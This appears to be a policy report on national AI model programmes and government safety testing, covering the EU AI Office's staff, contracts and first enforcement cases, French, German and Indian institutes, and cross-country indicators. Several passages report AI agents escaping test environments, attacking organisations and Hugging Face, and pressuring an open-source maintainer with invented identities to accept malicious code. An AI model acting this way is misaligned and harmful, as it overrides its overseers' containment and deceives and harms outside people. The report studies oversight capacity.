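None of the European public models released so far appears to reach the threshold. The estimates below use the same rule of thumb as the one for South Korea's A.X K1.

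| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM, first large version | 9 billion | 4 trillion | 2 × 10^23 | 2 percent |
| EuroLLM, later version | 22 billion | 4 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 5 percent |
| ALIA | 40 billion | About 9 trillion | 2 × 10^24 | 22 percent |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 63 percent |

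Apertus comes closest to the threshold, and a successor twice its size trained on the same text would pass it. OpenEuroLLM could also pass it, but is unlikely to unless a supercomputing centre donates a very large amount of computing time, because the project's €37.4 million is shared among twenty partners over three years.

Mistral has probably already passed the threshold of 10^25 operations. Its Large 2 model, from July 2024, has 123 billion parameters, so training it on about 14 trillion tokens, fewer than Apertus used, would have taken that many operations. Mistral has not published the figure. Schwab and colleagues, relying on outside estimates, place the company's models below 10^26 operations, a Californian law's threshold for frontier models. The strictest European duties therefore probably apply to Mistral, Europe's leading private developer, but not to the public projects.

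Governments that fine-tune a foreign model are even less likely to come under these duties. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a developer that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the extra training took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The rule leaves out projects like Greece's Krikri, which is based on Llama. This is reasonable for paperwork, since Meta knows more about Llama than the Greek developers do, but less so for safety, since fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

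The Act also exempts developers that publish their weights under a free licence from preparing the technical documentation, though they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that reach the systemic-risk threshold. Public developers generally publish their weights, so the developer of a typical European public model has only those two duties under this part of the Act, and neither concerns what the model could help an attacker do.

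Switzerland is outside the EU, but the Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market. The Swiss team behind Apertus designed the model with the Act's transparency rules in mind. Swiss law requires less, and Schwab and colleagues found no provision in it on evaluating general-purpose AI.

The Commission could designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, perhaps after an alert from the scientific panel, but it has little reason to do so for a model well behind the frontier. Making testing a condition of the grant would be simpler here too, since the EU is paying more than half of OpenEuroLLM's budget. But the AI Office would not be an entirely disinterested judge of the results, because its job includes promoting European AI as well as regulating it.

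### Staff and contracts

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. Its AI safety unit had 38 and its regulation and compliance unit 34. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The British institute, which has no law to enforce, has more than a hundred technical staff.

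The EU AI Office has been slow to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office once had just over 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of that year. By July 2026 it had grown by only about 20. It has recruited some strong researchers, though, including Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, who was the first member of the safety unit. In August it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor of computer science, as its lead scientific adviser. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

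The office is buying much of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it issued a €9.08 million tender in six parts, The EU AI Act Newsletter reported. Five parts each cover one risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and broader harm to society. The sixth pays for software to test AI agents.

The CBRN contract went to a group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, with SecureBio and SaferAI. Over three years they will work out how someone might use AI to make a CBRN weapon, set thresholds for concern, and try to find out how much real models would help, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). This is proper dangerous-capability evaluation, and none of the South Korean, Japanese or Gulf testers has published anything comparable.

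METR, an American non-profit that tests how well AI agents can work on their own, holds the contract on loss of control. The non-profit says the work supports the office's "approach and technical methods" and provides a small part of METR's income. The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the work on broader harm to society. That work runs to the end of 2028 and includes designing tests, monitoring risks and evaluating models when the office asks.

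The tender provides roughly €3 million a year for six subjects over about three years. That is less than a twentieth of what the British institute receives annually, although it excludes the salaries of the office's own staff. It is also about a quarter of OpenEuroLLM's budget, so the EU spends more on one family of public models than on outside help with testing models from all developers. The Commission has committed to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027, Schwab and colleagues report, so the imbalance may shrink.

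The contractors come from a small field in which the same organisations have several roles. METR tests models for their developers under voluntary agreements, and the British institute is one of its funders. SaferAI helps the office assess CBRN risks and was one of the organisations that publicly urged the Commission to use its new powers. The office would find it hard to get a second opinion from people with no connection to those who gave the first, though these ties do not make the contractors' work unreliable.

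Legal power at least reduces outside testers' problems with access. According to Schwab and colleagues, evaluators say companies give them inconsistent access, and days with a model when they would like weeks. Under Article 92 the office could demand access for an expert it appointed, but before that power took effect it had to ask. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to request access to Claude Mythos for the EU. The British institute had published its assessment of the model the month before.

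### The first cases

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. More than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes a clear change of tone from the previous year's cooperative approach. His firm represents model developers in Europe, so he knows the requests well but sees them from the companies' side.

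The office then turned to two incidents from the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and demanded more. Virkkunen said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

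By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Nobody has been fined, and there is no public record of the AI Office using Article 92 to evaluate a model.

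Both cases are difficult because the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The New York Times called the Hugging Face break-in a murky area for this reason. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but lawmakers wrote that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it is hard to apply to an agent that got out by accident. The Commission's case would be easier if either company had already released the model it was testing.

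The outcome will also affect public models. If the exemption holds, a university training a national model has no duties under the Act until it publishes the weights, no matter how it tests the model beforehand. If the Commission succeeds in applying Article 55 to internal research, it will have some authority over models before release, but only those large enough to count as a systemic risk.

Critics in Europe think the Commission is too slow. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies building the most capable models. That is sensible advice for reducing the largest risks, but following it would leave the office even less time for public models.

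Pressure from Washington discourages enforcement. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay a high price. Britain lost access to American models for 17 days at the White House's request. The EU has a legal right to demand access to models, but using it against an American company could cost the EU far more than the fine would bring in.

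### The French and German institutes

National institutes can test models that the AI Office has no reason to look at. France set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, in January 2025. It brings together four existing public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's national security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it.

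This arrangement let France start quickly with experienced people, especially in cybersecurity. Japan's institute also depends on other public bodies, and it has struggled to direct them. France's INESIA has no enforcement powers, so a serious finding about a large model would have to go to the AI Office before anyone could compel the developer to act.

Germany's institute was still mostly a plan in September 2026, three months after the National Security Council decided to create it. Wählisch recounts that the possibility of criminals using Claude Mythos to attack the country's financial system had drawn public attention to the subject. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were competing to host the institute, and the government had not decided what the institute should test or what would happen when it found something dangerous.

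Wählisch wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand changes and when the public should be told. The AI Act already covers part of this, because national market surveillance authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers over a general-purpose model. The German institute could therefore pass a finding to the national authority, which could refer it to the Commission. That route is slow for a dangerous model that is already public, and the Act's strictest duties do not apply to models below the threshold.

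He also warns that testing can cause harm. In July 2026, agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute had given the agents internet access and was not actively watching them. It disclosed the episode and began changing its methods. The incident resembles those for which the EU may investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. A new institute with fewer experienced staff would be more likely to make the same mistake.

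The outcome of the debate over the German institute's mandate will also determine whether the institute studies German models. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to study only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. That would exclude SOOFI, the model that German developers are training from scratch, unless it turned out far more capable than other public models. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want a broader remit that includes privacy, ethics, and the use of AI in health care, employment and policing. SOOFI could easily fall under that remit, but the tests would mostly examine how it affects its users rather than whether it could help someone build a weapon.

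## India: many model projects and a dispersed safety institute

India has more sovereign AI projects than any other country. CNAS counts 11 and names India among the few places with working programmes for computing, models and data together. India added four infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026, and the states of Tamil Nadu and Odisha also started projects. Its safety institute is much less advanced. The government announced the institute in January 2025, but in October 2026 the chief operating officer of the national AI programme still spoke of its formal establishment as a future step.

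### The IndiaAI Mission's budget

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (a little over $1 billion) over five years. IndiaAI, a division of the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY), runs it. The ministry gave the breakdown below to parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which reproduces it in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026).

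| Part of the mission | Five-year budget | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | ₹45.6 billion | 44 percent |
| Innovation Centre, which funds models | ₹19.7 billion | 19 percent |
| Finance for start-ups | ₹19.4 billion | 19 percent |
| Skills | ₹8.8 billion | 9 percent |
| Applications | ₹6.9 billion | 7 percent |
| Datasets | ₹2.0 billion | 2 percent |
| Overheads and contingency | ₹1.0 billion | 1 percent |
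| Safe and Trusted AI | ₹0.2 billion | 0.2 percent |

Safe and Trusted AI, the part of the mission that includes the safety institute, has a budget of ₹204.6 million. That is less than half a million dollars a year, roughly what the British institute spends in two days. Overheads get five times as much as Safe and Trusted AI, and the Innovation Centre gets about 96 times as much. The ministry probably set these amounts before it had decided to create an institute, and it may have moved money since. But the committee published them in March 2026, more than a year after the announcement, without any separate sum for the institute.

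Most government help for model developers is cheap computing time. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, says the government funds up to 25 percent of a start-up's computing costs through a mix of grants and equity. The government is set to receive 1 to 2 percent of Sarvam AI, the best-known of the developers, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Investors were valuing Sarvam at $1.5 billion, so the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. As a shareholder, the government could ask for safety tests, but it would also gain when Sarvam's products sell well.

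By July 2026 the mission had approved 9.3 million hours of GPU time for 237 projects, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament (ANI, *IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). That equals about 1,060 chips running continuously for a year, while each team left in the South Korean competition is getting about 1,000 chips for half a year. If all the Indian chips were Nvidia H100s running at a third of their peak speed, the 237 projects together would have used about 10^25 operations, the amount at which a single model comes under the EU's strictest duties. An Indian model near that threshold is unlikely for now, although developers can also buy computing time themselves.

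### Twenty models

The government has approved 20 models from 12 developers. Vaishnaw counts 12 of them as large language models and 8 as small ones. Four developers launched models at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026: Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket. Sarvam's models have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The larger one is bigger than Switzerland's Apertus or the Emirati K2-V2 but about a fifth of the size of South Korea's A.X K1. BharatGen's Param2 is multilingual, and Gnani makes a speech model that answers spoken questions aloud.

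Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that the models sometimes beat leading frontier models on tests in Indian languages, especially at understanding documents. That is plausible, since frontier developers have less reason to focus on Odia or Punjabi, but it is little evidence of the models' abilities in chemistry or hacking.

In June the start-up Avataar launched Varya, a video model with 14 billion parameters that the company says is 27 times cheaper to run than its rivals, according to The Pioneer's *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026). In November the mission released Soket's EKA-1 and two small models from ZenteiQ, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, which can run offline on a phone. Chariot-1, a language model and a speech generator trained from scratch, followed three weeks later. Its shared alphabet for 12 Indian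 scripts lets it represent Indian text with up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's system, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Using fewer tokens saves computing time, and the shared alphabet lets a model apply what it learns in one language to another.

EKA-1 is the model that most needs a dangerous-capability evaluation. Soket built it for mathematics, code, reasoning and agentic tasks in 22 Indian languages and English, and released it as an open model. Soket's chief executive says it suits banking, financial services and cybersecurity. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) describes the launch in detail but mentions no safety test. EKA-1 may well be too weak to help a competent attacker, but confirming this would require testing it.

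Officials have made larger claims for the Indian models. One said in November that some had reached up to 80 percent of the capacity of leading frontier models, but he named no test, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). South Korea's Motif 3, which the South Korean government calls the best model from outside the United States and China, reached about 77 percent of the leader's score on the Artificial Analysis index. So the Indian official was either describing narrower tests or claiming that India had overtaken South Korea.

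The same officials want defence, aerospace and other critical sectors to use Indian models, and may tell some departments to avoid foreign frontier models entirely. Using Indian models protects these users if a foreign supplier cuts off access. But a department could then replace an American model that the British institute has tested with an Indian one that no government institute has publicly tested. The defence ministry may do its own testing in secret, since it already develops language models that run without a connection to outside networks.

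### An institute made of partners

The IndiaAI Safety Institute has a small hub inside the IndiaAI Mission and relies on universities, companies and other bodies to do its work. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced this "hub and spoke" design and reported that the mission had secured more than 18,000 GPUs. In May 2025 IndiaAI invited organisations to become partners, and later extended the deadline to July. Each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the hub would divide the work among the cells according to their expertise.

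The design is attractive for a country with many good engineering schools and a tiny safety budget. France also assembled its institute from existing bodies, but those bodies already had public duties and experienced staff, whereas an Indian partner could be a start-up that applied through a web form. Because companies are eligible, a model developer could also become a partner, unless the detailed terms forbid it. Some tests are also hard to divide among partners. A biological weapons evaluation, for example, needs specialists, secure handling of the questions and someone to decide what to do about an alarming result.

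The institute's mandate is wide, but it doesn't explicitly include testing particular models. IndiaAI lists four tasks: research on Indian tools, benchmarks and ways of measuring risk; frameworks and guidelines for India; training; and preparing the country for the next generation of AI. The ministry had earlier consulted researchers and companies about an institute that would "rigorously assess AI models". The institute could still do this under the first or last task, but it has no duty to do so and no legal power to obtain a model.

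Sources disagree on whether the institute exists. IndiaAI states on its own page that the government has established it. But in October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said that the mission would add safety projects after the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). A week earlier, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) had argued that if India waits, others will define what AI safety means for the developing world. The institute most likely exists as a programme of grants but not yet as an organisation with its own staff. It has no published headcount and does not appear to have published any model evaluations.

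IndiaAI has awarded the grants to 13 projects in two rounds. It chose eight from more than 2,000 responses to the first call, and these projects cover subjects such as reducing bias, protecting privacy, auditing algorithms and making models forget particular data. It chose five more from over 400 proposals in October 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). If the whole safety budget went to these 13 projects, each would get about ₹16 million, or less than $200,000.

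Most of the second group deal with fraud or bias. One will detect cloned voices during a call, another will detect forged signatures, and a third will measure gender bias in language models that advise farmers. Anvil comes closest to testing a national model. It is a tool for attacking language models and assessing their safety, and is being built by a company called Globals ITES and the Indian Institute of Information Technology in Dharwad (Editorji's *IndiaAI's new initiatives for safe AI*). Anvil could become a useful shared tool, but British testers already give away their testing tool, Inspect, so India needs people to run the tests and interpret them more than it needs software.

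Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, complained in October that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". The project on gender bias should eventually produce one, but he is right that the mission has released models much faster than ways to measure them.

India is still outside the International Network. It could contribute, because members care about whether safeguards work in different languages, and Indian models cover more languages than most. Researchers in Qatar found that filters which worked well in English did badly in Arabic. The same may be true of Tamil or Bengali, and India is the obvious country to test this.

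### Voluntary guidelines

MeitY published its *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. They rest on seven principles, called sutras, and set up an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy and a committee of experts to advise it. They also give the safety institute responsibility for "technical validation & safety research". Under the guidelines, developers should adopt voluntary measures to reduce risk and, where possible, build compliance into the technology itself, an approach the ministry calls "techno-legal".

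None of this obliges a developer to test its model or let others test it. For deepfakes and misuse of personal data, the ministry relies on existing laws, mainly the Information Technology Act and the data protection act of 2023. Amal Mohanty, a lead writer of the Guidelines, told DW that India prefers self-regulation to the EU's detailed rules because it gives developers more freedom to innovate. The weakness of this approach is that the institute is supposed to validate models, but a developer can decline without breaking any rule.

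India does have a binding duty to report cyber incidents, and ministry officials say it already covers AI agents that act beyond their instructions. Schwab and colleagues found the same pattern in many countries, where AI incidents are reported through channels that governments built for other purposes. The Indian officials are tightening the deadlines and the requirements for what reports must contain. This will help the government learn from accidents, but only after the harm has occurred.

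The government may go further. On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days, with safety and security among its subjects and a large role for industry (Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026)). The paper had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)). Other governments have also struggled to write rules while the models change. Without waiting for a law, India could make safety tests a condition of subsidised computing time and require test results before it lists a model on AIKosh, the government platform that shares the mission's models with the public.

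### The government's case and its critics

Indian officials think the country's AI risks differ from those that worry Washington or London. Vaishnaw describes regulation as mainly about user safety, and the ministry's choice of safety projects suggests it is most concerned about fraud, bias and systems that fail in Indian languages. Scams that use cloned voices to persuade people to transfer money could do great harm in a country with more than 900 million internet users, even without any advance in frontier models.

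When researchers at American companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, officials at the ministry saw no reason for India to join them. *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (Business Standard, 2026) quotes one as saying "We are not at the frontier end of it" and reports their view that India had always aimed for applications and models that work for Indians. This is a fair argument against pausing research but not against testing, and the officials did not claim otherwise. It also fits badly with the claim, seven weeks later, that some Indian models had reached up to 80 percent of frontier capacity, and with the plan to use more of them in defence.

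Critics reply that frontier models affect India regardless of who builds them. Business Standard's August column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) describes frontier AI as a systemic operational and geopolitical risk and calls for India to build stronger evaluation and oversight. In Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026), industry experts accept that India needs its own approach, but they list both cyberattacks and deepfakes as risks and want binding rules as well as voluntary ones. Shrivastava himself cited Claude Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as reasons for proper regulation.

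The critics have the better argument on cyberattacks, since an attacker abroad can use a frontier model against an Indian bank. But testing Indian models would do little to prevent this. An Indian institute would need access to American models, which South Korea has found hard to get even with a working institute. The 13 projects are a sensible response to fraud and bias, and their main fault is their small size.

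### First projects in 2026

Ten countries first entered the CNAS index in the first half of 2026. Five are in Asia and the Pacific (Nepal, Pakistan, Cambodia, the Philippines and Papua New Guinea), three in Latin America and the Caribbean (Paraguay, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic) and two in Africa (Ghana and Egypt). CNAS classes them all as lower- or middle-income, whereas the governments in the index in 2023 were mostly rich, so the newcomers have less money for testers than the early builders had.

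Most of them probably have no model to test yet. In that period, 80 percent of all new projects were for infrastructure, and Ghana's is a computing project, one of the first two in sub-Saharan Africa. A data centre doesn't need a dangerous-capability evaluation, although its owner should know who is renting the chips and what for. Egypt is further along, with a model project based on Alibaba's Qwen. The project's developers could start by checking whether Qwen's safeguards still work in Arabic after the extra training.

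None of the ten belongs to the International Network, whose only African member is Kenya, and none is known to have a public body that runs dangerous-capability evaluations. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July, India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, said that the Global South must close "glaring capacity gaps" before it can take a meaningful part in governing AI (IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)). Most of the newcomers will at first build that capacity by spending on chips and data centres. If they follow India's order of spending, they will have their first models well before they have anyone who can test them.

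## Measuring the gap between model building and testing

India has approved 20 models and has not published a headcount for its safety institute. Britain has more than a hundred technical staff at its testing institute and no national model on the scale of South Korea's A.X K1. Most countries lie somewhere between the two. Eight indicators make it possible to compare them:

- public money for building AI, divided by public money for testing it
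- the number of technical staff who test models for the government
- the computing power those testers can use
- whether they can test companies' models before release
- whether they test how far a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks
- whether the government has published an evaluation of a model under its real name
- whether the testing body can order a developer to change or withdraw a model
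- membership of the International Network

Money alone is a poor measure of the gap between model building and testing. Tran's (2026) review of research on AI sovereignty, *Who Can Change Course?*, separates what a country owns from what its institutions can do. A ministry can host a model but still rely on the supplier to know how well it works, and a regulator can have strong powers but too few qualified people to use them. Tran also treats missing evidence about a capacity as an open question, so "missing" in the table means unknown, not zero.

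| | Building to testing money | Evaluators | Computing for testing | Pre-release access | Weapons and cyber tests | Results for named models | Power to act | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5 to 1 | Over 100 | Priority use of public computers | Yes, voluntary | Both | Yes | None | Yes |
| South Korea | 224 to 1 | 6 | 5 GPU servers | None promised | Both | One model | None | Yes |
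| Japan | 45 to 1 | Missing | Missing | None promised | Planned | None known | None | Yes |
| European Union | 4 to 1 | About 40 | Missing | No routine access | By contractors | None known | Yes | Yes |
| India | 507 to 1 | Missing | Missing | None known | None known | None known | None | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Missing | None known | Missing | Missing | None known | Developers' own | Powers, no testers | No |
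| Saudi Arabia | Missing | None known | Missing | Missing | None known | None known | Missing | No |
| Qatar | Missing | None known | Missing | Missing | None known | Developers' own | Missing | No |
| United States | Missing | 34 | Missing | Yes | Missing | Jointly with Britain | Missing | Yes |
| Singapore | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Guidance only | None known | None | Yes |
| Canada | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | None known | None | Yes |
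| Australia | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | None known | None | Yes |
| Kenya | Missing | None known | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | None | Yes |
| Taiwan | Missing | None known | Missing | Missing | Guidance only | Missing | None | No |

No government in the table is known to have published a dangerous-capability evaluation of its own national model. Britain and the United States are the only two known to routinely test leading companies' models before release. Otherwise, the countries differ mainly in whether they have models, government testers or both. Britain has testers but few models of its own, India and the Gulf states have models but no known government testers, and South Korea has models and a few testers. The named-model entries for Japan, Singapore, Canada, Australia and the EU rely partly on the South Korean science ministry's count, which missed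 at least one British report and may have missed others.

Singapore, Canada and Australia all have institutes, but they do different things. Singapore's government publishes test methods and leaves companies to apply them, although a 2023 strategy also commits the government to testing frontier models itself. Canada promised in a 2026 strategy to expand its institute. Canada also has a voluntary code for developers, but a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it. The state of New South Wales accounts for 13 of Australia's 25 provisions on evaluation. Its framework requires public agencies to ask whether an AI system resists shutdown or deceives people, which is unusually specific, but it does not apply to developers.

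Kenya has a seat in the Network but no known evaluation body, though a bill before its parliament would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. Taiwan has neither a seat nor a known evaluation body. Its risk framework of July 2026 tells government departments to classify AI risks in fifteen areas, including weapons, but classifying a risk is not the same as testing for it. The summary table in Schwab and colleagues credits Taiwan with some rules on evaluation, while the text says it has none. Much of the American row is missing because the CNAS index and Schwab and colleagues both focus on countries other than the two that lead in AI.

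### What one ratio hides

India's ratio is the easiest to calculate because a single published budget covers both model building and testing. The IndiaAI Mission has ₹103.7 billion over five years, of which ₹204.6 million is for Safe and Trusted AI. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the 507 in the table.

Most of the ₹103.7 billion does not pay for models, however. The Innovation Centre, which funds them, has ₹19.7 billion, or 96 times the safety budget. Using this figure instead of the total lowers the ratio by four-fifths, although testing capacity is the same.

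The testing side of the ratio also needs correcting, because only one of the 13 projects that the safety money supports, Anvil, comes close to testing national models. If the projects shared the money equally, Anvil would get about ₹15.7 million, and the Innovation Centre's budget is about 1,250 times that. The same budget therefore gives a ratio of 96, 507 or 1,250, depending on what counts as building and what counts as testing.

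Spending on chips is the main difficulty in measuring the building side. A supercomputer is a large expense, but it needs no dangerous-capability evaluation, and the government's testers may later use it. The British ratio of 5 to 1 compares the £1.1 billion sovereignty plan with the institute's four-year settlement. Without the £750 million for a supercomputer and chips, the ratio is about 1.5 to 1. CNAS keeps infrastructure and models in separate categories in its methodology note, which helps. It also warns that governments' funding figures differ in accounting methods, time periods and purchasing power, and that announced projects may never happen.

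Comparing ratios between countries is even riskier. Japan's ratio of 45 to 1 compares the AI money in its 2025 economic package with its safety institute's supplementary budget. It looks far better than South Korea's 224 to 1, although Japan's institute has tested far less than South Korea's. The European ratio looks best only because it compares funding for one family of models, OpenEuroLLM, with the AI Office's testing contracts, and leaves out every supercomputer in Europe.

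Spending on testing also need not rise in step with spending on models. A testing team has large fixed costs, such as specialists, secure facilities and question sets, so it can test a second model for much less than the first. A country that doubles its spending on models does not need twice as many testers unless it also releases many more models, or much more capable ones. A more useful measure is whether a competent team tested each model before release. Most of the national models in the table appear not to have had such a test.

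### Counting testers

Staff numbers seem more reliable than budget figures. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) puts the number of people evaluating AI safety at 200 in Britain, 34 in the United States and 6 in South Korea. It adds that South Korea is far behind Britain, the United States and Japan in budget and computing.

The three numbers probably do not count the same people, since Britain's 200 include everyone at its institute and South Korea's six are only the technical evaluators. Counting only Britain's technical staff cuts the ratio between the two countries from 33:1 to about 17:1, and some of those staff do research and never test a model. Edaily's figure for the United States could cover a whole centre or only its evaluators. The number of staff at Japan's institute who could test a model is unknown. A better count would change the size of the gaps but probably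 not the ranking.

The time testers can spend on each model matters more than the number of testers. South Korea's six evaluators covered 42 models in 16 months, or a little over two months of one person's work per model. The British institute tested more than 30 models in two years. If only a quarter of its hundred or so technical staff worked on those tests, each model would still have had about 20 months of one person's work, roughly nine times as much. This is a rough estimate, because the institute was growing during those two years. This difference explains how the Korean institute could test more models than the British one and still learn less about each.

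Computing is the least documented indicator. The only precise figure is South Korea's five servers, and Britain's priority access is to machines that the institute shares with many other researchers. Private support now makes the British total harder to measure. In October 2026 the chip company Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British AI safety researchers, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). If the institute gets a share, part of its testing capacity will depend on a company that sells chips to the developers it tests.

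### Testers without powers

Josephine Schwab and three colleagues at the non-profit Arcadia Impact wrote the most detailed study of governments' legal powers with Caio Machado of The Future Society, another non-profit. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they read the laws, guidelines, strategies and bills of 19 countries and the EU. They found 101 relevant documents and extracted 382 provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating AI, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded 205 cases in which a completed search found nothing. A language model proposed most of the classifications, the researchers checked every one, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each country.

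Of the 136 government provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law, and only two of those require a model's developer to evaluate it. Ninety provide for self-assessment, while thirty allow for an independent evaluator. Most provisions name a kind of test without defining what would count as passing it.

Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions. Of these, only the EU's AI Office has enforcement powers. The institutes in Britain, Canada, Germany, India, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France have none. Two AI bodies in the Emirates do have enforcement powers, but neither is known to employ anyone who tests models.

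The study describes the problem outside the EU as "a gap in authority rather than in capability". That fits Britain, where the institute can find a dangerous ability but cannot make a company fix it, but it does not fit most of the other countries. Germany's institute was still largely a plan in September 2026, India's had no published staff, and Japan's could not test models without help. Schwab and colleagues recorded the powers each body has on paper but did not measure its staff, budget or skills, so their method could not have detected a lack of capability. Giving India's institute the power to recall models would change little until it could identify the dangerous ones.

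A government can also have more influence over companies than its legal powers suggest. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and said the government had excluded some telecoms suppliers through guidance that never named them. The table's "none" for Japan may therefore understate the government's influence. Even so, a ministry needs a finding before it can press a company to act, and Japan's institute has produced few.

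A second reservation is that the researchers built their categories partly from the AI Act, which they acknowledge helps the EU to score well. This probably matters little for enforcement powers, which a body either has or lacks. They also suggest that a country without these powers could work around the gap by sharing its records of serious incidents with the AI Office, which can demand changes from developers. That could work for a model on sale in Europe, but it would be much less useful for a national model offered only in its home country.

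### Red-teaming in 24 countries

The second comparative study, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), comes from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the work. Most of the writing group were from Chinese institutions, and Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei were among the contributors. The study covers 24 countries, including China, the United States, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but not Qatar, Switzerland, Kenya or Taiwan.

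The researchers asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using public evidence up to 31 August 2026. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and gave each country one of five grades on each indicator. The top two grades mean a country has "relatively stable arrangements". On red-teaming, evaluation of whole systems and safety audits, fewer than 40 percent of the countries earned one of these grades, so nine at most. Eleven did so for safety research and 16 for setting standards. Like Schwab and colleagues, the World Internet Conference found that governments were further ahead in writing documents than in testing.

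The red-teaming figure probably overstates how much testing governments do. A country can earn the second-highest grade if its institutions have published red-teaming results for particular models and tests of whole systems or AI agents. The researchers accept companies' own safety reports as evidence, so a country could earn that grade through one developer's reports, without a single government tester. The criteria don't require tests for weapons or cyberattacks. A government that tests in secret, however, would get no credit. The World Internet Conference charts how the 24 countries did on each of the 22 indicators but gives no overall scores or rankings.

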